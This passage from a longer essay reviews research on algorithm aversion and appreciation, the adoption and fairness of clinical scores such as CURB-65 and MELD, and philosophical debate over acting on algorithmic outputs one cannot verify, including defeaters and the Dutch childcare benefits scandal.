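Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice under different labels and found the opposite of algorithm aversion. They measured how far people moved towards the advice. If a woman guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and changes her guess to 152, she has moved 9 of a possible 20 pounds, so she gave the advice a weight of 45 per cent.

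In an experiment with 202 people, that was the average weight given to advice attributed to an algorithm, compared with 30 per cent for advice attributed to other people. For predictions of how songs would rank in the charts, the figures were 37 and 21 per cent, and for predictions of romantic attraction, 38 and 26 per cent. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic attraction result, and on average they wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

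Much of the conflict with the earlier experiments can be explained by what the algorithm was compared with. In these three tasks, both kinds of advice came from outside sources, and participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. The preference for algorithms weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It also depended on expertise. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. Override requirements usually create conditions less favourable to the algorithm, because a professional must compare its score with her own judgement, often after years of seeing its mistakes.

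Boston University's *Algorithm Appreciation* reports another explanation, from Castelo and colleagues, that people accept algorithms more readily when deciding for others than for themselves. This may be part of the answer, but participants in the business school experiments abandoned the model even though they weren't making decisions about their own lives.

### Subjective tasks, special cases and high stakes

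Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem to depend on opinion or intuition. People are more willing to take an algorithm's advice on buying shares than on which joke a friend will enjoy. But they were more willing to trust an algorithm with the same task when it was described as measurable. Hiring could be seen either way, since an employer can present it as a search for the right personality or as a forecast of a candidate's sales.

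In medicine, people also fear receiving standard treatment for an unusual case. In a 2019 paper, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free test of their stress levels. About 40 per cent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, and about a quarter when a computer would, even though the researchers gave the same accuracy for both. They attribute the difference mainly to "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted more. The resistance disappeared when the computer tailored its care to the patient, when the patient was someone else, or when the computer only supported a doctor's decision.

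The worry is sometimes justified, as when Ana's bank ignores her delivery contract. But the experiments measured how unusual people felt, and people can feel unusual without having any fact that would change the prediction.

Higher stakes may also increase resistance. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) asked 143 German students to imagine running a business that could provide a service using either an algorithm or human experts. The algorithm succeeded 70 per cent of the time and the experts 60 per cent. Each student earned an extra 4 euros if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents on average, whatever the service was. The experts were chosen by 49.3 per cent of students when the service was driving, reading MRI scans or assessing criminal case files, compared with 29.2 per cent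 when it was dating, recipes or weather forecasts.

Filiz and colleagues compared six services that differ in more than their stakes, and they didn't vary the stakes within any one service. Students might doubt that a computer drives better than a person even after reading the figures, and some may have objected morally to letting one assess criminal cases. Filiz and colleagues also cite another experiment that varied the consequences of an algorithm's mistake and found no effect. If higher stakes do make people more resistant to algorithms, the acceptance of clinical scores is harder to explain, because doctors use them in decisions where a mistake can kill a patient.

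People can also judge the same loan decision differently depending on who made it. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed people identical predictions of whether applicants would repay, attributed either to a statistical model or to a human analyst. Participants rated the model's predictions as less accurate, less fair and less interpretable, and the gap appeared as soon as they saw one wrong prediction. They rated an unbiased model about the same as an analyst who was biased against women. This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which the public asks for a human decision-maker, because applicants may feel better treated by a person even when that person treats them no better than a model would.

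### Recent studies find less aversion

Later experiments weaken the case for a general dislike of algorithms. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked 349 people in Britain to judge whether answers to five economic questions were correct. Three groups saw the same answers. One group believed they came from economists, another believed they came from AI chatbots, and the third wasn't told the source. Participants didn't significantly favour the economists, whether the question had a clear mathematical answer or required judgement.

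This is good evidence that the label alone doesn't always put people off. But participants could read each question and answer, so they had less need to rely on the label, and nothing happened to them if the chatbot was wrong. The experiment was also better at ruling out large effects than small ones, because for the mathematical questions Antoniou counted the two sources as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 1.5 on a scale from −5 to +5.

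*In Praise of Computation* reports that people are about equally divided when choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many become more willing to choose the algorithm when they learn something about it, but many others don't. An average near 50 per cent can therefore hide two groups that would react very differently to the same automated decision.

Some people may hesitate over an algorithm's advice without distrusting it. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to look for fractures in X-rays, with advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person. Participants took longer when the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, even compared with advice labelled as an expert radiologist's. A model of their response times suggested that they wanted more evidence before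 deciding, but didn't consider the algorithm's advice less reliable. This extra caution could help protect reviewers against automation bias.

### Scoring one patient with pneumonia

A clinical score is a fixed, published rule that adds points for a few findings about a patient and links the total to a risk or an action. CURB-65, which Wei Shen Lim and colleagues published in 2003, estimates the risk that a patient with pneumonia will die within 30 days. They developed and tested it with data on 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands. It is named after its five items: confusion, urea, respiratory rate, blood pressure and an age of 65 or more.

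Walter, a 71-year-old man, comes to hospital with pneumonia. His doctor needs one blood test and a few minutes.

| Item | One point if | Walter | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | The patient is newly confused | He knows the date and where he is | 0 |
| Urea in the blood | Above 7 mmol per litre | 8.4 | 1 |
| Respiratory rate | 30 breaths a minute or more | 24 | 0 |
| Blood pressure | Upper figure below 90, or lower figure 60 or less | 118/58 | 1 |
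| Age | 65 or older | 71 | 1 |

Walter scores 3. In the patients used to build the score, the death rates for totals from 0 to 5 were 0.7, 3.2, 13, 17, 41.5 and 57 per cent, so his estimated risk of death is 17 per cent. Doctors usually treat a score of 3 or more as severe pneumonia and admit the patient to hospital. They may send a patient who scores 0 or 1 home with antibiotics.

Because the score is so simple, small differences in measurements can change the estimated risk a lot. If Walter's urea were 6.9 and his lower blood pressure figure 61, he would score 1, and his estimated risk would fall to 3.2 per cent although he would be almost as ill. A formula that used the exact measurements would avoid this jump, but a doctor couldn't work it out in her head.

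CURB-65 also leaves out important facts, such as oxygen levels. A 40-year-old with dangerously low oxygen could score 0, but no sensible doctor would send her home. Walter might have nobody to look after him, which would be a reason to admit him even with a low score. British guidelines tell doctors to use the score together with clinical judgement, so they are expected to watch for broken-leg cases. A bank could build a points table for loans with the same arithmetic, but Ana would have a harder time finding someone free to consider what the table leaves out.

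### Newborns, ankles and livers

The American anaesthetist Virginia Apgar published her score for newborn babies in 1953. A midwife, nurse or doctor gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour, usually one minute and five minutes after birth. The total predicts survival well for such a quick test. In a 2001 study of babies born at term in a Texas hospital, 244 of every 1,000 with a five-minute score of 3 or less died within four weeks, compared with 0.2 of every 1,000 who scored at least 7. But staff base few decisions on the score. They start to help a baby who isn't breathing before the first minute is up, and doctors' organisations warn against using the score to predict a child's later development.

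The Ottawa ankle rules, which Ian Stiell and colleagues in Canada introduced in 1992, don't use points. A patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray only if pressing on certain parts of those bones hurts, or if she couldn't take four steps right after the injury and still can't in the emergency department. A similar rule covers the middle of the foot. A 2003 review of 27 studies found that the rules missed very few fractures and could reduce X-rays by 30 to 40 per cent. They were much worse at identifying who did have a fracture, which the X-ray is used to determine.

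The MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease) has much greater consequences for patients. Since 2002 the United States has used it to rank most adults waiting for a liver transplant, with the sickest first. The previous system gave weight to waiting time and to signs that doctors had to judge themselves, such as the amount of fluid in the abdomen. The original formula used three blood tests: bilirubin, creatinine (which rises when the kidneys fail) and INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots.

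MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

A patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.6 and a creatinine of 1.0 scores 4.15 + 5.26 + 0 + 6.43 = 15.84, which rounds to 16. But the blood tests can't measure every danger. Someone with liver cancer may have fairly good results while the tumour grows too large for a transplant to help. Patients who meet set criteria therefore get exception points, and a transplant centre can ask a national board of specialists to grant them to other patients.

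This resembles an override, but peers outside the treating hospital make the decision, which keeps each doctor from just arguing for her own patient. Officials can also check the exceptions against results. At first, some patients with liver cancer received 29 points, but they got transplants so much faster than other patients that officials cut the number to 24 about a year later. Meehl wanted something close to this for broken-leg cases, with the exceptions recorded and tested to see whether they were justified.

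### Knowing a score and not using it

Many doctors do not fully accept clinical scores. In 2001, Ian Graham and colleagues published a survey of emergency physicians in five countries about the Ottawa ankle rules. Most physicians in Canada and the United States knew the rules, but only about a third of the Americans said they used them regularly, compared with roughly nine in ten Canadians.

Even doctors who say they regularly use a clinical rule may not be following it. In a later Canadian survey by Jamie Brehaut and colleagues, about 90 per cent of emergency physicians said they used the ankle rules always or most of the time when appropriate. Only 42 per cent based the decision to order an X-ray mainly on the rules, and fewer than a third could correctly remember their contents. Some of these doctors may have made good decisions anyway, but they weren't applying the validated rules.

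Doctors are less likely to use more complicated scores. The Pneumonia Severity Index predicts death from pneumonia at least as well as CURB-65, but it has 20 items. In a 2013 survey in Australia and New Zealand, only about one in eight respiratory specialists and one in three emergency physicians said they used it often. Algorithm use is also low in mental health. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, of whom 31 per cent used algorithms when making clinical predictions.

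Patients also have reservations about diagnostic aids. In 2007, Hal Arkes, Victoria Shaffer and Mitchell Medow asked students to imagine seeing a doctor about a possible ankle fracture, the problem the Ottawa rules address. Some read about a doctor who used a computer-based diagnostic aid, and others about one who used none. They rated the doctor without the aid as better at diagnosis, even when the aid came from a prestigious medical centre. Medical students and 74 patients in a clinic's waiting room showed the same pattern.

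Patients may object to the algorithm itself, not to doctors seeking help. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 2013 study, also led by Shaffer, in which people judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. These studies are old, and patients who use chatbots may now be more forgiving. The risk of being judged harshly still gives doctors a reason to calculate scores out of patients' sight, which could make the scores look more accepted than they are.

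### Why doctors and patients might accept a score

Six explanations are common, but few have been tested on clinical scores. Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments with other algorithms.

| Explanation | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Few, visible inputs | Tested directly on other models, with no gain in use |
| Arithmetic anyone can check | Conjecture |
| Published validation | Partial support from tests of other algorithms |
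| Professional endorsement | Conjecture for doctors; little help with patients |
| A doctor still owns the action | Direct support from experiments with patients and forecasters |
| A narrow question | Indirect support from studies of objective tasks |

Experiments have given little support to the idea that people trust a rule because they can see its few inputs. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices using a model that relied on either two facts or eight, and either showed or hid how it worked. People understood the simple, visible model better, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. Those who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing its large mistakes. Participants in the studies by Logg and colleagues gave more weight to an algorithm they knew almost nothing about. Simplicity may still help busy doctors, since a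 rule with five items is easier to remember than one with 20, but they won't necessarily trust a score because it is convenient.

Nobody seems to have tested whether easy arithmetic by itself makes people more willing to accept a score. MELD is a reason to doubt it, because hospitals accepted MELD even though it uses logarithms. But a specialist can check a MELD score with a calculator, and a patient can ask someone else to do so. Ana can't check her bank's score without the formula. Being able to check could matter more after a refusal, since most people have no reason to check before one.

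Antoniou reports a 2024 experiment in which people relied on an algorithm more when they had information about its performance, although they still used it too little. But published validation can't explain why Canadian doctors used the Ottawa rules so much more than American doctors, because the research was equally available in both countries. Professional endorsement might explain the difference, since the rules came from Canadian researchers who promoted them at home. Fear of being sued for a missed fracture, which may be stronger in the United States, might also explain it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

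The best-supported explanation is that a doctor still decides. When Longoni and colleagues described a computer as supporting a doctor, patients stopped resisting it. Forecasters also accepted a model once they could adjust it slightly. This explanation fits CURB-65 and the Ottawa rules well. It fits MELD less well, because a surgeon can decline a particular liver for her patient but can't move him up the list on her own authority. People may have accepted MELD because they liked the alternative less. Letting doctors favour their own patients would reassure a patient whose doctor did so, but it would worry others who needed the same liver.

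It probably also helps that clinical scores answer narrow questions. Someone can check within the hour whether an ankle needs an X-ray, but not whether a person is a good employee, so the ankle question is closer to the objective tasks people trust algorithms with most. But a narrow question isn't enough, because whether a borrower will default is also narrow and measurable, and people still rated a model's loan assessments as less fair than an analyst's.

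Two simpler explanations deserve more attention, though they are also conjecture. First, patients often don't know that a doctor has used a score, so they can't object to it, whereas a refused borrower may receive a letter that mentions one. Second, a doctor scores Walter's pneumonia to help him, while a bank scores Ana to protect its own money, so Walter has less reason to be suspicious even if both rules are equally accurate.

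People may not think of a short rule as an algorithm. Sunstein and Gaffe describe a commuter who takes public transport unless a taxi would save more than 20 minutes. This rule is an algorithm under the usual definitions, but the commuter probably wouldn't call it one. California's SB 947 reflects a similar intuition when it excludes calculators. If the word "algorithm" causes some of the resistance, a hospital could reduce it by calling its system a score, without changing how the system treats anyone.

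### How MELD became unfair to women

Acceptance can weaken when people discover that an input means different things for different patients. MELD used creatinine to measure kidney function, but muscle produces creatinine and women have less muscle on average, so a woman can have a lower level than a man with the same kidney function. At age 55, a level of 1.0 in a woman indicates roughly the same kidney function as 1.3 in a man. If both have the bilirubin and INR from the earlier example, the original formula gives her 16 points and him 18. He gets the liver first, although their organs are failing to about the same degree.

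In a 2008 study, Cynthia Moylan and colleagues compared transplants before and after the switch to MELD. The gap between women and men grew under MELD. About 40 per cent of women received a liver within three years, compared with 49 per cent of men, and women were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant. Creatinine was only one possible cause, since smaller patients also have fewer suitable livers to choose from. Black patients had been more likely than white patients to die or become too sick under the old system, but this difference was no longer significant under MELD.

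The United States adopted a revised version, MELD 3.0, in July 2023. It gives women 1.33 extra points, adds albumin, a blood protein, and limits how far a high creatinine level can raise the score. The correction came 15 years after Moylan's study, a long time for a formula that anyone could inspect. Once adopted, though, it applied to every woman on the list at the same time.

### Race in kidney formulas

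In the dispute over kidney function, by contrast, critics wanted to remove a personal characteristic from the formula. Laboratories use creatinine, age and sex to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 formula widely used in American hospitals also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Black participants in the research behind it had higher creatinine levels than others with the same measured kidney function.

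That multiplier could delay a transplant. American patients who aren't on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney when their estimated function falls to 20 or below. Suppose the formula gives a patient who isn't Black an estimate of 18. A Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level would get 18 × 1.159 = 20.9, so he couldn't start building up waiting time until his kidneys got worse.

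Critics objected that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever biological difference the researchers had measured. In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula without race. The national transplant network banned the use of race-based estimates the next year, and in 2023 it began requiring hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. By early 2024, more than 14,000 patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time.

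The new formula mostly redistributed the error. In the study that introduced it, the old formula overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 units in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Someone who cared only about average accuracy might have kept the old formula, but its errors made Black patients look healthier than they were when they needed access to treatment. Choosing between the formulas meant deciding who would bear the errors, which no validation study could settle.

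In both disputes, outsiders could see which number caused the problem and calculate its effect on a patient. A visible formula is easier to criticise than a doctor's private judgement, and also easier to correct. Britain has had more difficulty with a more complicated score. Since 2018 it has offered many donated livers according to a calculation that uses 28 facts about the patient and the donor to predict how much longer the patient would live with a transplant. Critics found that the score tended to rank younger patients low, partly because it counted survival only over the next five years. If a 30-year-old might gain 40 years from a new liver, the score ignored most of them, and she could not have discovered this by adding up her own points.

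## May you act on an algorithm's output if you cannot tell whether it is right?

You may usually act on an output you can't check if you know how often such outputs are right and have no sign that this one is an exception. But you should act on that probability rather than treat the prediction as a fact. Philosophers disagree about whether a person needs more than this, and the answer affects what an organisation should give a reviewer before asking her to approve a decision.

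### A recruiter with a wrong score

Nina recruits staff for a call centre. A program scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 based on a recorded interview, and she has two minutes for each file. Tom scores 38, so Nina concludes that he is unsuitable and rejects him. He would have done the job well, but he scored low because the program handled his accent badly.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong*, discuss recruiters in this position who use HireVue's scoring system. The recruiters could in principle watch the interviews but are under too much time pressure to do so.

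Nina has broken a norm that Hawthorne and Stanley (2008) defend in *Knowledge and Action*. They hold that when a choice depends on whether a claim is true, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. A choice depends on a claim if the best option changes with whether the claim is true. Nina's choice depends on whether Tom is unsuitable, because she should reject him if he is and put him forward if he isn't.

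Knowledge requires truth. Someone may have excellent reasons to believe that a shop is open, but they don't know that it is if it is shut. Nina therefore didn't know that Tom was unsuitable, however good the program's record was.

Hawthorne and Stanley draw their evidence from how people criticise each other. If Hannah leads Sarah down the wrong street on a hunch about where a restaurant is, Sarah can object that Hannah didn't know the restaurant was there. Even near-certainty may not be enough to act on. If you hold one of 10,000 tickets in a lottery with a $5,000 prize, you will almost certainly lose, but it would be absurd to reason "I will lose, so I should sell my ticket for a cent", since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average.

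Someone can break this norm without deserving blame. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp give the example of a person who goes to the fridge for milk he bought yesterday, unaware that somebody has stolen it. He acts on a false belief, but nobody would call him irrational. Hawthorne and Stanley would say that he broke the norm and has an excuse.

They are less willing to excuse people who know the limits of their own knowledge. They consider it inexcusable for a doctor to use a needle when he knows that he doesn't know it is safe, even if it turns out to be clean. So Nina has a good excuse if the developers led her to believe that low scores are practically never wrong. But if her employer has told her that one low score in five is wrong, she knows that she doesn't know Tom is unsuitable, and her only excuse is lack of time.

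### Knowledge, truth or good reasons?

Other philosophers think the norm is too demanding. Littlejohn (2009), in *Must We Act Only on What We Know?*, imagines Audrey, who repays a ten-dollar debt with a genuine note in an area that, unknown to her, is full of counterfeits. Her belief that she has repaid the debt is true and reasonable, but most philosophers would deny that she knows it, because she could easily have had a fake. Littlejohn sees nothing wrong with her acting on that belief. He thinks a true belief is enough if it is not unreasonably held.

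Truth still matters on this view. Littlejohn describes a prison guard, under orders to shoot escapees, who takes aim at an actor who looks exactly like an escaping prisoner. His mistake is reasonable, but that gives him only an excuse, and a colleague who knows the truth may stop him by force. By the same reasoning, a colleague who has watched Tom's interview may block the rejection, even though Nina is not to blame.

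Buijsman and Veluwenkamp list Littlejohn among those who require only a justified belief. That view would mean that Nina did nothing wrong at all, which is hard to reconcile with what Littlejohn says about the guard. They also mention Gerken, who requires "warrant" (roughly, good enough grounds for the belief), and Weiner, who requires only truth. If justified belief or warrant is enough, Nina may act on a wrong score when she has good grounds to trust the program, for example because its developers have correctly told her that it is reliable overall.

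Brown (2008) argues in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* that the standard for acting on a belief varies with the situation, and that less than knowledge is sometimes enough. For example, a woman checks the timetable online and leaves her office to catch the 12.20 train. Hackers have replaced the timetable with last season's, but the 12.20 happens to be in both. She doesn't know that the train leaves at 12.20, yet it seems entirely appropriate for her to rely on it, and her partner wouldn't criticise her if he learned about the hackers.

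Sometimes knowing something is not enough to justify acting on it. In Brown's example, a surgeon examined a patient in the morning and knows that the left kidney is the diseased one. She should still check the records before removing it, because a mistake would do great harm. Some defenders of the knowledge norm would reply that she no longer knows which kidney it is once so much depends on it, but on both views she has to check the records.

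The norms differ most clearly when the score is wrong but nothing shows it, or when it is right only by luck. A score would be right by luck if, for example, the program scored another applicant's recording under Tom's name and rated him unsuitable, and Tom happened to be unsuitable.

| What Nina needs | Score wrong, no warning | Score right by luck | Score wrong, warning ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
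| Knowledge | Norm broken, perhaps excusably | Norm broken, perhaps excusably | Norm broken, poor excuse |
| Truth | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| A true belief, reasonably held | Broken, with an excuse | Kept | Broken |
| Justified belief or warrant | Kept | Kept | Broken |
| A standard that varies with the stakes | Unsettled | Kept if her evidence suits the stakes | Probably broken |

The entry is "unsettled" because Brown's example against requiring knowledge involves a belief that happens to be true, so we can't tell from it what she would say about a false belief.

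These disagreements matter for how we judge Nina, but much less for what her employer should do. If a warning was available and would have changed her decision, each of these norms gives the employer a reason to show her the warning.

### Acting on a probability

Nobody can wait for certainty before every decision. Hawthorne and Stanley consider a driver looking for a restaurant who reaches a fork without a map or phone and thinks the restaurant is probably on the left. It is rational for him to turn left, although he doesn't know the restaurant is there. They say he may treat "it is probably on the left" as his reason, as long as he knows that it probably is. He may also act directly on the evidence, such as the fact that three of the five people he asked pointed left.

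To make a credit decision, a loan officer needs to know the probability that the applicant will default. Ana's estimated risk is 9 per cent, so an officer who reasoned "she will default" would be relying on a claim that is 91 per cent likely to be false.

Nina could use the same approach if she had the figures. Suppose the call centre once hired 500 people without looking at their scores, and 70 of the 100 who scored below 40 failed their probation. If Nina knows this and nothing else that bears on Tom's prospects, she can truthfully say that he has a 70 per cent chance of failing. She would be following the norm if she rejected him, even though he would in fact have passed, because her claim about his chances would still be true.

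What she may do with a probability depends on how high it is. In Hawthorne and Stanley's example, someone who believes that rain is very likely takes an umbrella on her walk, but would cancel the walk if she believed that it would rain. A 70 per cent risk that Tom is unsuitable might justify watching ten minutes of his recording, whereas knowing that he was unsuitable would justify rejecting him at once. If 300 other applicants each had a risk of 20 per cent, Tom's 70 per cent risk might also justify rejecting him.

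### What a well-calibrated score leaves to the user

A score is well calibrated if its percentages match what happens, so that about nine in every hundred applicants given a 9 per cent chance of defaulting do default. A user can rely on such a score without breaking the knowledge norm, even if she can't check any single prediction, but she has to know that the score is well calibrated, which the number on her screen doesn't show.

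She needs to know that the score is a probability. Tom's 38 can't be read as a 38 per cent chance until someone has compared the scores with results. She also needs to know that the comparison was recent and covered people like the ones she is judging. Calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. If 5 per cent of all borrowers default, a program that gives every applicant 5 per cent is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish a safe borrower from a risky one.

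The hardest condition concerns what else the officer knows. Hawthorne and Stanley define probability as the chance of something given everything a person knows, so a new fact can change it. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have an estimated default risk of 9 per cent, and 90 of them default. Of the 1,000, 100 have just signed a delivery contract like Ana's, and only two of those default. The estimate is correct for the 1,000, but an officer who knows about the contract and these figures should put Ana's risk at 2 per cent and lend to her.

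An officer who never asks about contracts can go on saying truthfully that, as far as he knows, her risk is 9 per cent. The knowledge norm doesn't oblige him to find out more, which is why a legal duty to hear the applicant adds something to it. (Whether a known frequency among similar people is a fair basis for a decision about one person is a separate objection, which concerns purely statistical evidence.)

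A user who has had no chance to learn how reliable the score is may have an excuse for acting on it. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss someone who rushes out with an umbrella before learning the chance of rain. They think she breaks the norm, but for an understandable reason. That excuse suits a person in a hurry one morning, but it is much weaker for an employer that has used a program for two years without testing it, especially since the employer can test it once for all its recruiters.

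### Depending on a system you cannot check

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call a user "epistemically dependent" on a system if it is difficult for her to verify its outputs independently. Dependence is a matter of degree, and a recruiter with half an hour per applicant is less dependent than Nina because the recruiter has time to watch the recording. Long experience with a system may show a user how reliable it is overall, but it does little to help her identify the cases where it is wrong.

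A transparent system can leave its user just as dependent. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that flips a coin to choose between two answers. The user understands it completely and still can't tell whether the answer is right. Similarly, Ana's loan officer could read the bank's whole formula and see that her debt counts against her. To learn that she has repaid it, he would have to ask her or the other lender.

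They propose that designers build systems that look for evidence against their own outputs and show it to the user. Philosophers call such evidence a defeater. A rebutting defeater counts directly against the conclusion. An undercutting defeater shows that the source of the conclusion is unreliable in this case, without showing that the conclusion is false.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a reason of each kind in 1983, when an early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He doubted that anyone would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he also distrusted the system. He reported a false alarm, and it turned out later that sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the system.

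### The USS Vincennes

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, and killed 290 people. As Buijsman and Veluwenkamp retell it, the ship's equipment did not malfunction. It first correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the second attempt returned "military" because the operator had forgotten to reset the equipment's range and had picked up a stationary aircraft at a nearby Iranian base.

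The crew had a commercial flight schedule that listed Flight 655. The schedule was a rebutting defeater, because a scheduled airliner at that time and place is evidence that the aircraft was civilian. But the room was dark, the ship's sharp turns sent papers flying, and the area's four time zones confused the man checking the schedule. The aircraft was also climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but that information was on screens far from the one that showed the flight path. A message that the operator hadn't reset the range would have been an undercutting defeater, because it would have made the "military" label worthless without showing what the aircraft was.

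A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds differ. Suppose one in five aircraft near the ship is military, and the equipment labels 90 per cent of military aircraft and 5 per cent of civilian aircraft "military". A military aircraft is then 18 times as likely as a civilian one to get that label. The label therefore raises the odds that an aircraft is military from 1 to 4 to 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of 82 per cent.

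- **Undercutting:** With the range wrongly set, suppose the label appears for 60 per cent of military aircraft and 50 per cent of civilian ones. It is now only 1.2 times as likely for a military aircraft, so the probability is 23 per cent, close to the 20 per cent before anyone saw the label.
- **Rebutting:** Suppose instead that the range is right, but the schedule lists an airliner, which is 50 times as likely if the aircraft is civilian. The odds of 4.5 to 1 fall to 0.09 to 1, or about 8 per cent.

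Kotzen, whose definitions Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use, measures the support that evidence E gives a hypothesis H, against background knowledge K, as

log [ p(E | H & K) / p(E | not-H & K) ]

Adding an undercutting defeater to K lowers this figure, here from log 18 to log 1.2. A rebutting defeater makes H less likely with or without E.

The difference matters because an undercutting defeater may leave a reviewer with no answer. If Nina learns that the program often misreads Tom's accent, she should stop relying on the 38, but she has no reason yet to think he is good. She has to watch the recording or pass the file to someone who can. An excellent reference from a previous employer would be a rebutting defeater and would give her a reason to put him forward.

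### Five ways to be wrong

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp use Failure Mode and Effects Analysis to find useful defeaters. Engineers using this method list the ways a product might fail, how likely each failure is, what it would cause and how to prevent it. The list for automated outputs has five sources of error.

| Source of error | Example | Evidence that could help the user |
|---|---|---|
| General inaccuracy | A program that is right 90 per cent of the time sees a dog in a video as a cat | A display showing that it relied on the grass; a second program that detects barking |
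| Changed conditions | New training schemes help job seekers whom an old model rates as hard to employ | A warning that the case is unlike the training data; the fact that the person qualifies for a scheme |
| Missing facts | A model knows a job seeker's school degrees but not the coding she has learned since | A chance for her to supply the fact |
| Bias | A program rejects a woman after recommending a man with the same qualifications | The earlier recommendation; a test that changes only her sex |
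| Spurious correlations | A program claims to detect criminals from photographs of faces | Scientific evidence that no such link exists |

Ana's contract is an example of a missing fact. Her repaid debt doesn't fit the list well, because the error may be in the record and not in the rule. This suggests adding data errors as a sixth source. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp say the list may be incomplete.

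A warning on a reviewer's screen will do little to counter spurious correlations, because they affect every output. The remedy is to read the research before building the system and, in some cases, to decide not to build it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp apply their proposal to the Dutch tax agency's system for checking benefit applications for fraud. The agency introduced the system in 2011, and in 2013 it added an algorithm that scored applications for risk and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. The algorithm wrongly labelled many people with dual nationality. In June 2019 the agency decided to stop including dual nationality in its database queries, but investigators later found that staff had kept requesting and using the data. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. The affair played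 an important part in the government's resignation in 2021.

An official made the final decision on whether to treat an applicant as suspicious, so the system formally had a human reviewer. But managers had deliberately given her as little information as possible. She saw only whether the system had flagged the application as suspicious, with no reasons and no other source to check the result against.

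Once the reviewer had decided to investigate, she could look at all of the applicant's data, but this came too late to undo the effect of a wrong label. Full information is less useful to a reviewer who already suspects the person, and staff often viewed labelled applicants very critically. Checking everything also took a long time, and small errors in an application could lead to penalties.

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest evidence that the official could have had at the start. The agency had built the system after a fraud in which criminals registered Bulgarians at fake Dutch addresses, so an applicant who had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years was unlikely to be part of it. Many people working with the system knew that the criminals had since changed their methods, but nobody updated the model. The system could have displayed a warning about this with any label that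 relied heavily on Bulgarian nationality. Applicants could also have sent confirmation from their childcare provider.

A more speculative suggestion concerns the distance between the applicant's home and the childcare provider, which the system also used. If fraudsters first named nearby providers and then switched to distant ones once this pattern became known, a nearby provider would become evidence of honesty. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp could not verify how the fraudsters behaved, and the agency never published all of its indicators.

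The system could have checked for bias by testing whether an application would still look suspicious if only the nationality changed. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp class a finding of bias as a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the label is false. It seems closer to an undercutting defeater, because it shows that the label depends on something irrelevant but gives no evidence that the applicant is honest. An official who received such a warning should disregard the label and judge the application as she would any other.

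### The limits of warnings

A warning is usually a reason to investigate an output, not to reverse it. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 40 wrong. A warning appears on 60 per cent of the wrong decisions and 5 per cent of the right ones, so there are 24 + 48 = 72 warnings, and two-thirds are false alarms. A reviewer who reversed all 72 decisions would correct 24 mistakes and make 48 new ones. If she investigated all 72 and always reached the right answer, she would correct the same 24 mistakes without making any new ones.

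Buijsman and Veluwenkamp accept that users may struggle to weigh several pieces of evidence, and that somebody has to decide how strong a defeater must be before the system shows it. They expect this threshold to depend on the stakes. They also concede that users still depend on the system as a whole, since the warnings are part of it. In the example, 16 wrong decisions carry no warning, so a reviewer may check them less carefully.

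Designers can only plan for faults they have thought of or are willing to look for. The Dutch managers chose to withhold information, so a better list of possible reasons to doubt the output wouldn't have changed their minds. And even when a warning is well placed, the person who reads it may still trust the output because of automation bias.

### Should the output replace your own reasons?

Suppose a reviewer has her own reasons, but the system is more reliable than she is. She could set her reasons aside and adopt its answer, or weigh the two together. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, lists the choice between these options among the questions philosophers still face about AI systems that act like experts.

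In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls the first option "AI preemptionism". It applies only to a system that is actually better placed than the user to find the truth in some field. The main argument for it is the system's track record. When the two disagree, the system is right more often than the user, so giving weight to her own view will usually make her less accurate unless she can tell when the system is wrong.

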